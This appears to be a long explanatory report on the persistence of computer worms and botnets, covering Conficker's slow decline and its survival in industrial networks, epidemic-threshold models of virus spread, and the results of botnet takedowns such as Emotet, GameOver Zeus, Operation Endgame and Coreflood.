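The starting number hardly affects the result, because doubling it to 12 million machines adds only one half-life, a year and a half. The result depends heavily on the rate and on the assumption that the rate stays constant. As a rough check, the same formula, starting from 6 million at the end of 2010, gives just over a million machines for September 2014, close to the "nearly a million" that Asghari and colleagues report. Part of that agreement is luck, because the 6 million is a count of addresses from 2009 and the rate is a median across countries. The check also covers less than four years of decline, while the calculation runs for 33.

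The true tail may well be longer, because a single rate treats all infected machines as equally likely to be cleaned in a given week. Machines with attentive owners are cleaned first, so those that remain are increasingly the neglected ones, and the rate falls. In an invented example, 1 percent of the 6 million machines are in places where the decline is only 0.002 a week, or 10 percent a year, and the rest follow the median. By September 2014 the slow group would have raised the total by about 3 percent, too little to notice in data this noisy. By the end of 2023 it would be the larger of the two groups. In October 2026 some 15,000 machines would be left, compared with 3,700 under the single rate, and the last would disappear after 106 years.

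Conficker also kept spreading while people cleaned, so the measured rate is the cleaning rate minus the reinfection rate. Epidemic theory addresses whether spreading can keep a small remnant alive indefinitely. The sinkhole could not detect machines without internet access, so the 0.009 figure leaves out the networks where a worm can go undetected longest. Old computers also break, and a factory that replaces its control system removes every infection on it at once, which could shorten the tail. Nobody has measured the net effect of these factors.

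### National cleanup centres made no visible difference

No one in particular is responsible for cleaning up a neutralised worm, and around 2010 several countries tried to give the job to national anti-botnet centres. These centres collect data on infected machines from sinkholes and other sources, tell internet providers which of their customers are infected, and offer those customers help with removal. Germany's centre, botfrei, opened in 2010 with a call centre and a website offering free tools. An OECD report listed six countries with such schemes in late 2011: Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

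Asghari and colleagues expected these countries to have slower growth, lower peaks and above all faster cleanup, but found no clear evidence of any of the three. They ranked all the countries by decay rate and used the Wilcoxon rank-sum test to check whether one group tended to rank higher than the other. The p-value was 0.54, meaning that if the centres made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

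Because so few countries had centres, such a test could easily miss a modest effect. The timing also put the centres at a disadvantage, since staff at the German one said that much of the country's response to Conficker took place before it opened. Still, the countries with centres were scattered throughout the ranking, and a large effect would have been visible.

The researchers considered why the centres had done poorly. The centres worked mainly through internet providers, and in 2010 between 64 and 89 percent of the Conficker machines in the countries with schemes were on the networks of ordinary retail providers, so missed infections in companies and universities seem unlikely to be the main reason. At least some centres seem to have included Conficker in their work, since participants in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed the sinkhole data on to providers. Perhaps the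 providers did little with it, because a worm that nobody controlled looked like a small risk and contacting customers costs money.

That last explanation seems the most likely, and it limits what the result can show about removal in general, because the cleanup campaigns targeted a worm that people no longer feared. The same providers might do more against something that was still causing serious harm. However, two North American providers that had notified their customers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated notices and others were reinfected soon after cleaning. Infections at both companies had peaked at low levels, which the researchers took as a sign that the companies' efforts had helped. Finland, where a notification scheme had run since 2005, had low infection rates throughout.

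### Who stayed infected

Countries differed widely in how many machines caught the worm, and a few background facts about each country explain most of the variation. Conficker ran only on certain versions of Windows, so countries where more people used Windows XP and Vista had higher peaks. The researchers removed that effect by measuring infections per vulnerable user. A country's score on an index of computing and communications development and its rate of software piracy together accounted for 78 percent of the remaining variation, measured on a logarithmic scale. Holding the other factor constant, a country with low development had a peak 2.2 times that of one with high development, and a country with high piracy had a peak 5.5 times that of one with low piracy.

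People who use unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable their copy. Microsoft supplied security updates to unlicensed copies, but the Rendon Group notes that some of these computers could not install them until the owner had manually installed an earlier package. Turning off automatic updates also blocks Microsoft's removal tool, which is delivered through them.

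Piracy and development were correlated with the height of a country's peak, but the researchers did not tie them to the speed of the decline. Belarus had one of the higher peaks and the fastest decay of all, so a high peak did not mean a slow cleanup. Replacing an infected computer also gets rid of the worm, but Asghari and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.26, between the decay of Conficker and the decay in the market share of Windows XP and Vista. In many countries Conficker shrank more slowly than those versions of Windows did, which means the people who still had it were slower than average to replace their computers. Had they replaced them at the average rate, the worm would have disappeared faster there even if nobody had cleaned a machine. The researchers also wondered whether some infections were on forgotten embedded systems, computers built into other equipment, with no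 user to notice them.

A long-standing infection is a sign that a machine is open to others. The researchers also had access to a sinkhole for GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet. Over six weeks at the end of 2014 it logged 1.9 million addresses, of which 284,000, or 15 percent, also appeared in the Conficker logs. Shared and changing addresses distort this figure too, and matching the two logs day by day lowers it to 6 percent. That is still surprisingly high, since both infections were rare among internet users and independent lists of malicious addresses typically overlap by less than 1 percent. The overlap gives internet providers a reason to deal with customers' Conficker infections even though the worm has been abandoned.

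### Detections and infections

Many later figures for Conficker come from antivirus companies and count detections rather than infections. A detection means that a company's product found the worm on a machine running that product. If somebody plugs an infected USB stick into an up-to-date office computer, the software blocks the worm and reports a detection, even though the computer was never infected. An old factory computer with no working antivirus can spread Conficker for a decade without appearing in these figures. Detections can therefore rise while infections fall, or fall while infections rise.

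Senki reports that an early scan by Panda Security found the worm on about 115,000 of 2 million computers, or 6 percent, but the people who had their computers scanned may have been the ones who suspected something was wrong. For 2020, Carhart and Hoff cite Trend Micro data that showed Conficker on hundreds of industrial computers. That figure is a minimum and covers only the machines Trend Micro could see, so comparing it with the sinkhole's 2014 count of a million would not show how much the worm had declined.

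Carhart and Hoff give no total, but their casework at Dragos makes a low figure hard to believe. They describe Conficker as still among the most common malware in industrial networks worldwide, 18 years after its release, and say that requests for help with old infections are rising as firms install monitoring. If only about 3,700 infected machines remained, as the constant rate implies for 2026, a single security company would be unlikely to keep finding them. This is an impression from a company that sells the cleanup, but it fits the argument about slow groups and concerns machines that the sinkhole mostly could not detect.

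### Old worms in factories

Conficker persists in industrial plants because they still use the old computers it runs on. Offices replace their equipment every three to seven years, while control systems are built to stay in place for decades. A refinery that installed one in 2003 may still run it on Windows XP, since replacing it requires the vendor's certification, a long shutdown and perhaps millions of dollars. The vendor may no longer exist, and Carhart and Hoff have dealt with essential machines whose builder had died without leaving documentation. Where a patch is available, a plant may be able to stop to install it only once or twice a year, if at all. The worm also spreads through the file-sharing functions that the control computers use to exchange data, and switching those off can leave operators unable to see or control the process.

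Existing protection weakens over time. Subscriptions lapse, somebody retires the server that supplied antivirus updates, and firewall exceptions accumulate as engineers ask for access. Nobody notices because the plant keeps running. No fully supported product still provides continuous, centrally managed protection for the oldest versions of Windows.

Other old self-copying programs still spread through industrial sites alongside Conficker. Sality, which dates from 2003, is strictly a virus, because it attaches itself to program files and starts again whenever somebody runs one. Its copies take orders from each other without a central server. That function usually doesn't work in a plant without internet access, but the copying continues. An engineer can carry Sality into an isolated network by copying an infected installer onto a USB stick. In 2022 Dragos found that people on social media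 were selling password-recovery software for industrial controllers that installed Sality when it ran. Gamarue, Palevo and Virut travel the same way. These programs do not compete for machines, and Carhart's blog post *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) says that it is not uncommon to find between 10 and 70 separate worms at one site.

Cleaning such a network often fails. Carhart and Hoff, who are sometimes called in after a firm's second or third expensive attempt, say the usual mistake is to clean the machines before closing the routes of infection. On a network without internal barriers, Conficker can return to a cleaned machine almost at once from an unpatched neighbour, and WannaCry takes minutes. Sality returns as soon as somebody opens an infected file on a shared drive. Machines that were not connected during the cleanup, such as a spare computer on a shelf or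 the laptop of a contractor who visits once a year, bring the worm back later. Carhart and Hoff recommend first splitting up the network and locking down its shared folders, then cleaning one zone at a time, and tracking down every device that was not connected.

A plant then watches its network for the worm's traffic, often for a few days to a few weeks, spot-checks some machines and asks staff about devices the screening may have missed. If nothing turns up, it declares the work complete. Carhart and Hoff caution that completion means only that the firm has dealt with the machines it set out to deal with, and that infections may remain elsewhere in the plant.

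Some owners decide not to clean their machines, and Carhart and Hoff think that can be reasonable, provided the infection is stable, nobody is directing it, and the owner understands how it spreads. The case is stronger if the owner sees no safe time to shut down, if the manufacturer thinks that cleaning is more likely than the worm to break the system, or if the machines are due for replacement anyway. Carhart and Hoff have seen machines run for years with a quiet infection and then fail when somebody tried to remove it, and Carhart writes that some mishandled responses nearly closed businesses. An owner who chooses to wait should record the decision and who made it, keep monitoring the network, and agree in advance what would change their mind, such as signs that an intruder is using the access the worm gained.

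A worm left in place can do harm even when nobody is directing it. Carhart and Hoff report several cases in which old malware made ageing Windows machines unstable enough to disrupt a plant's operations. Dragos's chief executive, Robert Lee, claims that Conficker has done industrial firms more damage than China, Russia and Iran together, though he gives no figures. The label "neutralised" fits Conficker well on the open internet, because nobody has been able to direct the A and B machines since 2009, but less well inside some factories, where the worm still does harm.

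A machine whose owner has chosen to leave the worm in place can also act as a reservoir, meaning one or more machines that stay infected and can reinfect others after a cleanup. Carhart and Hoff list such a machine among the likely sources when an old worm returns to a plant that had been declared clean. The others include a contractor's device and a route that the firm wrongly believed it had closed.

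## How long computer viruses last: survival counts and epidemic models

Conficker is a single worm that people remember because it lasted. Researchers at IBM in the 1990s, and two physicists soon afterwards, studied large numbers of viruses, including hundreds that are now forgotten.

### Most viruses hardly spread

From about 1990, a laboratory at IBM recorded virus incidents among several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large companies that used antivirus software and reported infections centrally. *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* (1992) reported that Kephart and White's collection held more than 700 viruses, of which only 15 to 20 percent had ever appeared in this population. Two viruses, Stoned and Jerusalem, caused 34 percent of the incidents in 1991. The ten most common caused 69 percent, and 73 others caused the rest. Half of those 73 appeared only once.

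The share fell as people wrote more viruses. White, Kephart and Chess put it at under 10 percent of several thousand in *Computer Viruses* (1995), and Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues updated it to about 5 percent of more than 10,000 in *Fighting Computer Viruses* (1997). These shares are probably somewhat low for the world as a whole, because the PCs were well protected and mostly American. In 1991 the IBM team saw 35 different viruses in North America and 69 elsewhere. Many viruses in the collection may also never have had a real chance to spread, since antivirus researchers exchanged samples.

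*Getting Lucky*, a 1997 article, argued that most successful computer viruses were no more cleverly designed than unsuccessful ones and had survived their first few infections by chance.

### Survival on the prevalence lists

In *Epidemic Spreading in Scale-Free Networks* (2001), the physicists Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani measured how long computer viruses stayed in circulation, using monthly prevalence lists from the trade magazine *Virus Bulletin* for the 50 months from February 1996 to March 2000. They sorted 814 viruses into three types. File viruses infect application programs, boot viruses infect the part of a disk that starts the computer, and macro viruses are scripts inside documents such as spreadsheets. For each type they calculated P(*t*), the fraction of viruses still in circulation *t* months after first appearing.

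The fraction dropped sharply in the first two months. After that it followed an exponential curve:

P(*t*) ∝ e^(−*t*/τ)

The characteristic lifetime, τ, is the time it takes for the number of surviving viruses to fall to 37 percent (1/e) of what it was. It was about 14 months for boot and macro viruses and 6 to 9 months for file viruses, for which the graph uses 7 months. On an exponential curve, the risk of disappearing does not change with age. With a τ of 14 months, about 7 percent of the remaining viruses disappear each month, whether they have been around for six months or two years.

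| Type | τ | Time for half to disappear | Left after one year | Left after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot and macro viruses | 14 months | 9.7 months | 42% | 18% |
| File viruses | 7 months | 4.9 months | 18% | 3% |

The percentages follow from the formula and apply to viruses that have already survived the first two months.

"Surviving" here means that people were still reporting the virus. Vespignani's slides for a talk, *The Role of Connectivity Patterns in Computer Virus Spreading*, define it as still being "in the wild" and mention that ILOVEYOU was still on the list of such viruses after two years. A virus that remained on a few hundred computers without antivirus software could drop off the lists and count as dead. The 14 months therefore measure how long a virus stayed common enough to notice, and its last copy may have lasted much longer. The 14-month figure is also not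 comparable with Conficker's 77-week half-life, which counts machines rather than viruses.

The survival calculation counted only viruses that both appeared and disappeared within the 50 months, so it left out any that outlasted the period. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found similar values of τ when they used shorter periods, which suggests that the curve is reliable for typical viruses. It can't show how many viruses last for a decade.

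Even so, the lifetimes were long compared with the days or weeks antivirus companies took to release a remedy after the first report of a new virus. A remedy alone evidently did not eliminate a virus, and epidemic models offer an explanation.

### A model with reinfection

The usual starting point is the susceptible-infected-susceptible model, or SIS. Every machine is either infected or healthy, and a machine that somebody has cleaned can catch the virus again. Suppose that each machine exchanges files with *k* others, that an infected machine infects each of these contacts at a rate ν, and that owners clean infected machines at a rate δ. If ρ is the infected fraction of all machines, then

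dρ/d*t* = ν*k*ρ(1 − ρ) − δρ

The first term is the rate of new infections, which falls as fewer healthy machines remain, and the second is the rate of cleaning. In *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani derive the main result from an equivalent equation. While infections are rare, 1 − ρ is close to 1, so their number grows only if ν*k* is greater than δ. This means the ratio of spreading to cleaning, ν/δ, must exceed the epidemic threshold, 1/*k*. Above the threshold the infected fraction settles at 1 − δ/(ν*k*), and below it the infection dies out.

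In an invented example, a million machines each exchange files with 10 others, and an infected machine stays infected for 20 days on average, so the recovery rate δ is 0.05 a day. The threshold for ν/δ is 1/10, so the threshold for the infection rate ν is 0.005 a day.

- With ν at 0.004, an infected machine infects 0.8 others on average before its owner cleans it. If 1,000 machines start out infected, the number shrinks by about 1 percent a day, halves every 69 days, and reaches one after about 690 days.
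- With ν at 0.006, an infected machine infects 1.2 others at first. The number grows by about 1 percent a day, then levels off at 1 − 1/1.2, or one sixth of all machines. Some 167,000 machines stay infected for as long as nobody changes their habits.

A virus above the threshold can still die out early, because its first few copies may all meet alert owners. *Die-out Probability in SIS Epidemic Processes on Networks* (2016) gives the probability as approximately 1/*x*^*n*, where *x* is the ratio of ν/δ to the threshold and *n* is the number of machines infected at the start. The second virus, for which *x* is 1.2, has an 83 percent chance of dying out if it starts on one machine and a 16 percent chance if it starts on ten. This supports the argument about luck in *Getting Lucky* and may account for part of the sharp early drop in the survival curve. Likewise, a cleanup that reduces this virus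 to ten machines but leaves the rates unchanged has about a one in six chance of eradicating it.

The IBM data describe a population below the threshold. Kephart and White defined an incident as one arrival of a virus from outside and all the infections that followed from it. Incidents averaged 3.4 PCs while companies were introducing their antivirus measures, and 1.6 PCs in 1991. If each infected PC infects R others on average, and R is below 1, one arrival leads to an average total of 1 + R + R² + …, or 1/(1 − R), infections. By that formula, R fell from about 0.7 to about 0.4. The estimate is rough, partly because the IBM team also counted incidents in which somebody caught the infected diskette before it reached any PC.

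The model fits the worldwide figures badly. Successful viruses typically rose for a year or so and then levelled off, as the model predicts, but at about one computer in 1,000 or fewer. For the model to produce a plateau of 1 in 1,000, each infected machine would have to infect 1.001 others on average. At 0.999 the virus would die out, and at 1.1 it would infect 9 percent of all computers, so every successful virus would have needed a rate just above the threshold of 1. The viruses' long lifetimes make this harder to believe, since they suggest rates well above the threshold.

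Kephart and colleagues thought part of the answer was that people share files in cliques. If Alice shares files with Bob and Bob with Carol, Alice and Carol probably share files too, so a virus soon reaches machines that already have it. In simulations, this sharing pattern slowed the spread to roughly the observed pace and lowered the plateau, though not enough to match the observed level.

### How long an infection takes to die out

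Below the threshold, the number of infected machines shrinks by a roughly constant percentage in each period, so the time until the last one is clean grows only with the logarithm of the starting number. The 690 days in the example come from dividing ln 1,000 by 0.01, the same calculation as for Conficker's last machine. *Learn to Vaccinate* (2025) includes a proof that this holds for a network of any shape, as long as the infection is below a threshold that depends on the network.

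Above the threshold, the infection dies out only if every infected machine happens to be cleaned before any of them passes it on. This can happen fairly soon in a small network, but the expected time grows exponentially with the number of machines, roughly as e^(*cN*) for *N* machines and some constant *c*. If *c* is 0.05 and a cleaning period is 20 days, a network of 100 machines would stay infected for about 8 years (e^5 ≈ 148 periods), one of 200 machines for about 1,200 years, and one of 400 for about 27 million years. In practice, an infection above the threshold in a large network lasts until the infection or cleaning rate changes.

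Very close to the epidemic threshold, the average extinction time grows with system size faster than it does below the threshold but more slowly than it does above it. *Infection Spreading and Stochastic Extinction in Finite Spatially Inhomogeneous Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible and Susceptible-Infected-Recovered* (2026) reports 500 simulations for each system size, in which this time grew as a power of the size.

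Even if the time a worm takes to die out grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines, it can be long, as Conficker's projected 33 years show. Conficker's infections fell by a net 0.9 percent a week, which could have happened in two ways. Owners may have cleaned 0.9 percent of the infected machines each week while the worm no longer spread at all. Or they may have cleaned 9 percent a week while each infected machine infected an average of 0.9 others before it was cleaned. In the second case, closing the routes of infection would have made the decline ten times faster and cut the 33 years to about three. The two cases can't be distinguished from the sinkhole counts, which is partly why Asghari and colleagues gave up on epidemic curves.

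The same theory explains how a worm can survive in one place while total infections fall. The internet as a whole can be below the threshold while one factory network is above it because the factory's machines are unpatched and share folders freely. In the example above, a pocket of 100 machines would probably lose the worm by chance within a decade or so, but a pocket of 200 would keep it until somebody intervened.

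Infections above the threshold also have a distinctive distribution of survival times. *Extinction time for the contact process on general graphs* (Schapira and Valesin, 2015) studies a close relative of the SIS model and proves that extinction time in large networks follows an exponential distribution if the infection rate is high enough. The *Virus Bulletin* data follow the same curve, and Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's simulations produced both that curve and the initial sharp drop.

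The exponential survival curve is weaker evidence for the model than it looks. Any cause that removes viruses at a steady rate, such as the replacement of old computers, also produces an exponential curve. The theorem concerns one infection on one network, while the survival curve pools hundreds of viruses that presumably spread at different rates. Mixing short-lived and long-lived viruses should normally make the curve flatten out over time on a logarithmic scale, so the straight line observed still needs an explanation.

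### Why a few highly connected machines matter

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani suggested that low but lasting infection seemed puzzling because models assumed that all machines have about the same number of contacts. In a scale-free network, the share of machines with *k* links is proportional to *k* raised to a negative power, about −2.5 for the internet, so a few machines, the hubs, have far more links than the average.

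Hubs count twice in an epidemic, because a machine with many links is both more likely to catch the virus and able to pass it to more others. Let Θ be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an infected machine. While infections are rare, the fraction of machines with *k* links that are infected is about (ν/δ)*k*Θ. A random link is also *k* times as likely to lead to a machine with *k* links as to a machine with one. Putting these together gives

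Θ = (ν/δ) × (⟨*k*²⟩ / ⟨*k*⟩) × Θ

where ⟨*k*⟩ is the average number of links and ⟨*k*²⟩ the average of its square. The infection can sustain itself only if the factor multiplying Θ on the right is at least 1, so the threshold is ⟨*k*⟩/⟨*k*²⟩.

Squaring gives the hubs much more weight. If 99 percent of machines have 5 links and 1 percent have 500, the average is 9.95, close to the earlier example's 10, but the average square, ⟨*k*²⟩, is about 2,525, and the threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.004. The first invented virus, with a ν/δ of 0.08, died out in the network where every machine had 10 links, but here it would be at about 20 times the threshold. In an infinite scale-free network with an exponent of 3 or less, ⟨*k*²⟩ is infinite and the threshold is zero, so even the weakest virus persists.

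The formula above neglects some of the correlations between neighbouring machines. A more exact approach describes the network as a table with a 1 for each linked pair of machines and a 0 for every other pair. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives the usual definition of the threshold as one divided by the largest eigenvalue of this table, a number that measures how tightly connected the network is. One hub linked to 10,000 machines makes the largest eigenvalue at least 100, the square root of 10,000, so the threshold is 0.01 or less. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) points out that the eigenvalue can't exceed the number of links of the best-connected machine, so a network without hubs always has a substantial threshold.

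*Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions* (2009) proved that the threshold is also zero for exponents above 3, where the two physicists had expected it to be positive. Mountford, Mourrat and colleagues proved in *Exponential extinction time of the contact process on finite graphs* (2012) that the time to extinction grows exponentially with network size at any infection rate. The approximate formula leaves out the way a hub infects its neighbours and they infect it again after each cleaning, so a single hub can keep an infection going for a very long time. According to *The effects of individual versus community-influenced isolation on SIS epidemic persistence* (2025), the threshold is positive in networks where machines with many links are rare enough.

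When the model includes hubs, infection can persist at a low level without a finely tuned rate. In the physicists' simulated network, where each machine has six links on average, the infected fraction is about 2e^(−1/(3λ)) for small values of λ = ν/δ. A λ of 0.05 gives 0.25 percent infected and a λ of 0.04 gives 0.05 percent. Both values of λ are far below 1/6, the threshold for infection to persist if every machine had exactly six links, and a small change in λ changes the level of infection without wiping it out.

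It is less certain that the viruses on the *Virus Bulletin* lists spread over such a network. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani argued that all three types probably did, since their survival curves had the same shape, but an exponential curve has many possible causes. The idea suits email viruses, and a study of email exchange within a community of users found a scale-free pattern. It suits boot viruses less well, because people spread those by lending diskettes. A worm that attacks random internet addresses does not depend on a machine's regular contacts.

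Another objection is that the 2001 result relied on infected machines being able to catch the virus again, as Lloyd, a researcher who had studied the same question with a colleague, told eWeek's *Under the Microscope*. If cleaning also makes a machine immune, the virus eventually runs out of machines to infect, though hubs still affect how many it reaches first. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks*, by Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié, found that the same eigenvalue separates small outbreaks from large ones on some realistic networks, including ones with hubs. Whether machines become immune depends on how their owners clean them. Installing the missing patch protects a machine against a worm that relies on one flaw, but a machine can be reinfected if its owner removes the worm without fixing the flaw.

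### Finite networks and targeted protection

Real networks are finite, so even the largest hub has a limited number of links and the threshold is above zero. The threshold shrinks as the network grows. Vespignani estimates that, for an exponent of 2.5, it is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of machines, so a network 1,000 times larger has a threshold a tenth as high. Even when hubs have only a few hundred links, the threshold is about a tenth of what it would be if every machine had the average number of links.

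In a network with hubs, immunising the hubs can stop a virus with far fewer immune machines than immunising at random. If defenders immunise a random fraction *g* of machines, the virus dies out once *g* exceeds 1 − threshold/(ν/δ). For the second virus in the network with 10 links per machine, this fraction is 1 − 0.1/0.12, or 17 percent. For the first virus in the network with hubs, it is 1 − 0.004/0.08, or 95 percent. Immunising only the hubs, which are 1 percent of the machines, would also be enough. No remaining machine would then have more than 5 links, so the threshold would be at least 1/5, well above the virus's ν/δ of 0.08.

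Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated random and targeted immunisation at a ν/δ of 0.25. Random immunisation lowered the infection slowly and eliminated it only when it covered every machine, while immunising the best-connected 16 percent was enough to eliminate it. They thought antivirus software had failed to eradicate viruses because its use was effectively random, depending on the goodwill of individual users and administrators. Targeted protection requires defenders to know which machines are the hubs and to have access to them, and the simulation did not test whether they could do this on the internet.

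### What the models leave out

**Reservoirs.** The basic models assume that owners clean all machines at the same rate and that no viruses arrive from outside. The companies in the IBM study were below the threshold and still had incidents every quarter, because viruses kept arriving from the rest of the world, which acted as a reservoir. Kephart and White also noted that a cleanup could miss one infected diskette, which would later start a second outbreak.

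White and colleagues concluded that changes in computers affected which viruses declined worldwide more than antivirus software did. The Brain virus spread when people started their PCs from diskettes, and it nearly vanished once most PCs had hard disks. Stoned spread through 5.25-inch diskettes and declined with them. The Jerusalem virus was among the most common in 1990, but the IBM team saw only five incidents in 1994. It infected program files, and Windows 3 often would not start on a machine with such a virus, so users had to remove it to get back to work. Antivirus software could detect all the common viruses, but only some declined, which is good evidence that something else was responsible.

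Windows 95 spread during the years of the *Virus Bulletin* study, and Kephart and colleagues attribute a steep fall in boot viruses to it. The 14-month lifetime may therefore partly reflect how fast people bought new computers in the late 1990s, which would limit how far the survival figures apply to other programs. The same viruses might have lasted much longer on machines that nobody replaced, as Conficker has in factories.

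The cleaning rate δ is a constant in the equation, but people clean more when they are worried. In early 1992, news reports warned that the Michelangelo virus would destroy data on millions of PCs on 6 March. Many people bought antivirus software and found far more copies of other viruses than of Michelangelo. Incidents fell for a few months and then rose again, as the model implies when cleaning increases only temporarily.

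Defenders can also build a lasting response into the network. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) describes a "kill signal", in which finding an infected machine prompts checks of its neighbours, and suggests this may be why so few machines in well-protected companies had viruses. *The Impact of Countermeasure Spreading on the Prevalence of Computer Viruses* models remedies that also spread from machine to machine, and finds that they reduce infection significantly if they spread faster than the virus or over a more favourable network.

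**Programs that adapt.** The spreading rate ν is also constant in the model, but even a fixed program can be hard to describe with one rate. The review *Computer Virus Propagation Models* notes that the Nimda worm spread in four ways, and that the reviewers knew of no model that covered several at once. In the model's terms, Conficker's authors raised ν with version B after Microsoft's patch had lowered it. A program that could find new ways to spread on its own might raise ν repeatedly, so defenders who had pushed it below the threshold would have to keep checking that it stayed there.

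## Takedowns: what happened to botnets after they were seized

Conficker's authors stopped defending their worm in 2009, but most botnets have operators who still make money from them. When police or companies take down a botnet by seizing or redirecting its command channel, the operators often rebuild it. Takedowns therefore provide before-and-after evidence on removing malware that someone is working to keep running. Few of these programs are worms, however. Their operators spread them through spam, hacked websites or other criminals' malware, so the botnets stop growing when the operators stop working.

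### Emotet and GameOver Zeus

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details. According to WeLiveSecurity's *What's up with Emotet* (2023), it became one of the world's most widespread threats and delivered other criminals' malware to the machines it infected. Infected machines sent spam through stolen email accounts, but someone had to open an attachment or click a link for Emotet to infect another machine.

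In January 2021 police from eight countries took control of Emotet's servers. Emotet had apparently infected about 1.6 million computers since the previous April, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Police replaced the malware on the servers with a file of their own, which infected machines downloaded as a routine update. The file cut the machines off from Emotet's operators but did not remove any other malware that Emotet had installed. On 25 April the file removed Emotet itself, as police had programmed it to do.

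Emotet came back on 14 November 2021, nine and a half months after the takedown. The operators did not need the machines they had lost, because another botnet, TrickBot, installed new copies on machines it already controlled. *Emotet Redux* (2022), by the research team at the network company Lumen, counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries by early March 2022, or 8 percent of the earlier total. The 8 percent figure understates the recovery, because the earlier count covered more than nine months and the new one less than four. Per month of counting, the new botnet was at roughly a fifth of the old level. After 4 March the number of active machines dropped to 2,855 and then began to climb again, for reasons Lumen did not explain. Emotet's spam stopped in spring 2023 without another big police operation, perhaps partly because Microsoft had begun to block the kind of document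 it relied on.

GameOver Zeus, a banking botnet, had no central server to seize. Infected machines passed orders to one another, and if that failed they could try 1,000 generated domain names a week. Its operators infected machines mostly through spam from another botnet, so it was not a worm. Researchers tried to take it over in 2012 and again in January 2013 by feeding infected machines false lists of neighbours, so that they would contact only the researchers' sinkholes. The second attempt captured nearly the whole network for a short time. But the operators could still reach a few machines, and within about two weeks they had used those to send out an update and regain control of the rest.

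At the end of May 2014 the FBI and police in about ten other countries closed all the channels at once. A federal court in Pittsburgh authorised redirecting the domain names, and prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the botnet of between 500,000 and a million machines. Less than six weeks later, researchers found a new version that no longer used the peer-to-peer network and relied on generated domain names alone. Sinkholes run by the security company Arbor Networks recorded about 12,000 addresses for it that July, and it never approached the size of the original.

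Most of the machines in the GameOver Zeus botnet stayed infected after its takedown. Asghari and colleagues found 1.9 million addresses in its sinkhole logs from half a year later. The takedown still neutralised the botnet, and the operators, who had won back their network in 2013, did not do so again.

### Operation Endgame, 2024 to 2026

Since May 2024, police in Europe and North America have been seizing malware infrastructure in a series of rounds called Operation Endgame, mostly targeting programs that give ransomware gangs a way into a network. *Major operation to take down dangerous malware systems* (2024), from Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, describes the campaign as a follow-up to the Emotet takedown. Eurojust announced the next rounds in *Coordinated action to take down the most dangerous malware variants* (2025), *Authorities continue to protect citizens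 from cybercriminals during major malware operation* (2025) and *Operation Endgame continues* (2026).

| Round | Main targets | Infrastructure seized or disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | IcedID, Pikabot, Smokeloader, Bumblebee, Trickbot | over 100 servers |
| May 2025 | Bumblebee, DanaBot, Latrodectus, Qakbot and others | over 300 servers |
| November 2025 | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | over 1,000 servers |
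| June 2026 | SocGholish, StealC, Amadey | 326 servers, 142 domains |
| November 2026 | Gootloader, CastleRAT, StealC | 235 servers, 257 domains |

None of the main targets is strictly a worm. Gootloader, for example, relied on people searching the web for legal documents and opening a fake one on a hacked website. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that police cleaned 681 of these websites. This stops new infections from those sites but leaves the malware on computers that already have it. The US Justice Department counts at least 25,000 such computers, while Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame* (2026), which follows the German authorities, gives millions. According to the same article, police had acted against 17 kinds of malware since 2024, obtained 47 arrest warrants and secured more than €270 million.

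Police targeted StealC, a program that steals passwords, in June 2026 and again in November. In under five months, its operators had adapted their servers and resumed work, mostly at a hosting company called Virtualine, which police shut down in late October. Investigators dismantled 102 StealC servers in November, but the June announcement gave only a combined total for three programs, so outsiders can't tell how this compares with the size of the old network. Martin (2026) notes in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* that the November action brought no arrests or charges. Carsten Meywirth, head of the cybercrime department at Germany's federal police, argued that operators who rebuild leave new leads for investigators.

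Other targets also returned. Researchers saw Bumblebee in use again in October 2024, less than five months after the first round, and DanaBot in November 2025, six months after its seizure. Latrodectus, a target in May 2025, must have had many servers in the following half-year, because it left Spamhaus' list of the 20 largest families only in the first half of 2026 (*Botnet Threat Update*, 2026). Spamhaus tracks the servers criminals use to control infected machines.

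Rhadamanthys, another password stealer, dropped off the Spamhaus list at the same time and may not have recovered. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* (2026) reports more than 525,000 infections between March and November 2025, when police seized it. In the next half-year, the twentieth entry on the list had 65 servers, so Rhadamanthys can't have had many more than that.

The total number of command servers is about the same as before Endgame. Spamhaus found 15,226 in the second half of 2023 and 14,952 in the first half of 2026, after a rise to 21,425 in between. The count includes tools that security testers also use legitimately, and nobody knows how many servers there would have been without Endgame. Still, if the campaign had permanently removed a large part of the market, the count should have fallen more clearly.

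### Deleting malware through its own command channel

Seizing a botnet's servers leaves the malware on the infected machines. In a few cases police have also used the command channel to stop or delete the malware.

Coreflood had infected more than two million computers and had been stealing banking passwords for most of a decade when the US government acted against it in April 2011. It reached many of the computers through malicious websites, and could also copy itself across a company's network once an administrator logged on to an infected machine. The Justice Department filed a civil suit against 13 unnamed defendants, and a federal court in Connecticut allowed the government to replace the operators' server with its own. When an infected machine in the United States contacted the new server, the server sent a command that stopped Coreflood. The program started again at every reboot, so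 the server had to repeat the command. Daily contacts from US machines fell from nearly 800,000 to under 100,000 in little more than a week.

The court's order covered the stop command, but the government sought owners' written consent before deleting anything. By June, 24 organisations had agreed, and the FBI had sent commands to delete Coreflood from about 19,000 computers. Other US machines kept a dormant copy until antivirus software removed it. Machines abroad did not receive the stop command, but they lost contact with the operators. Coreflood is not known to have returned.

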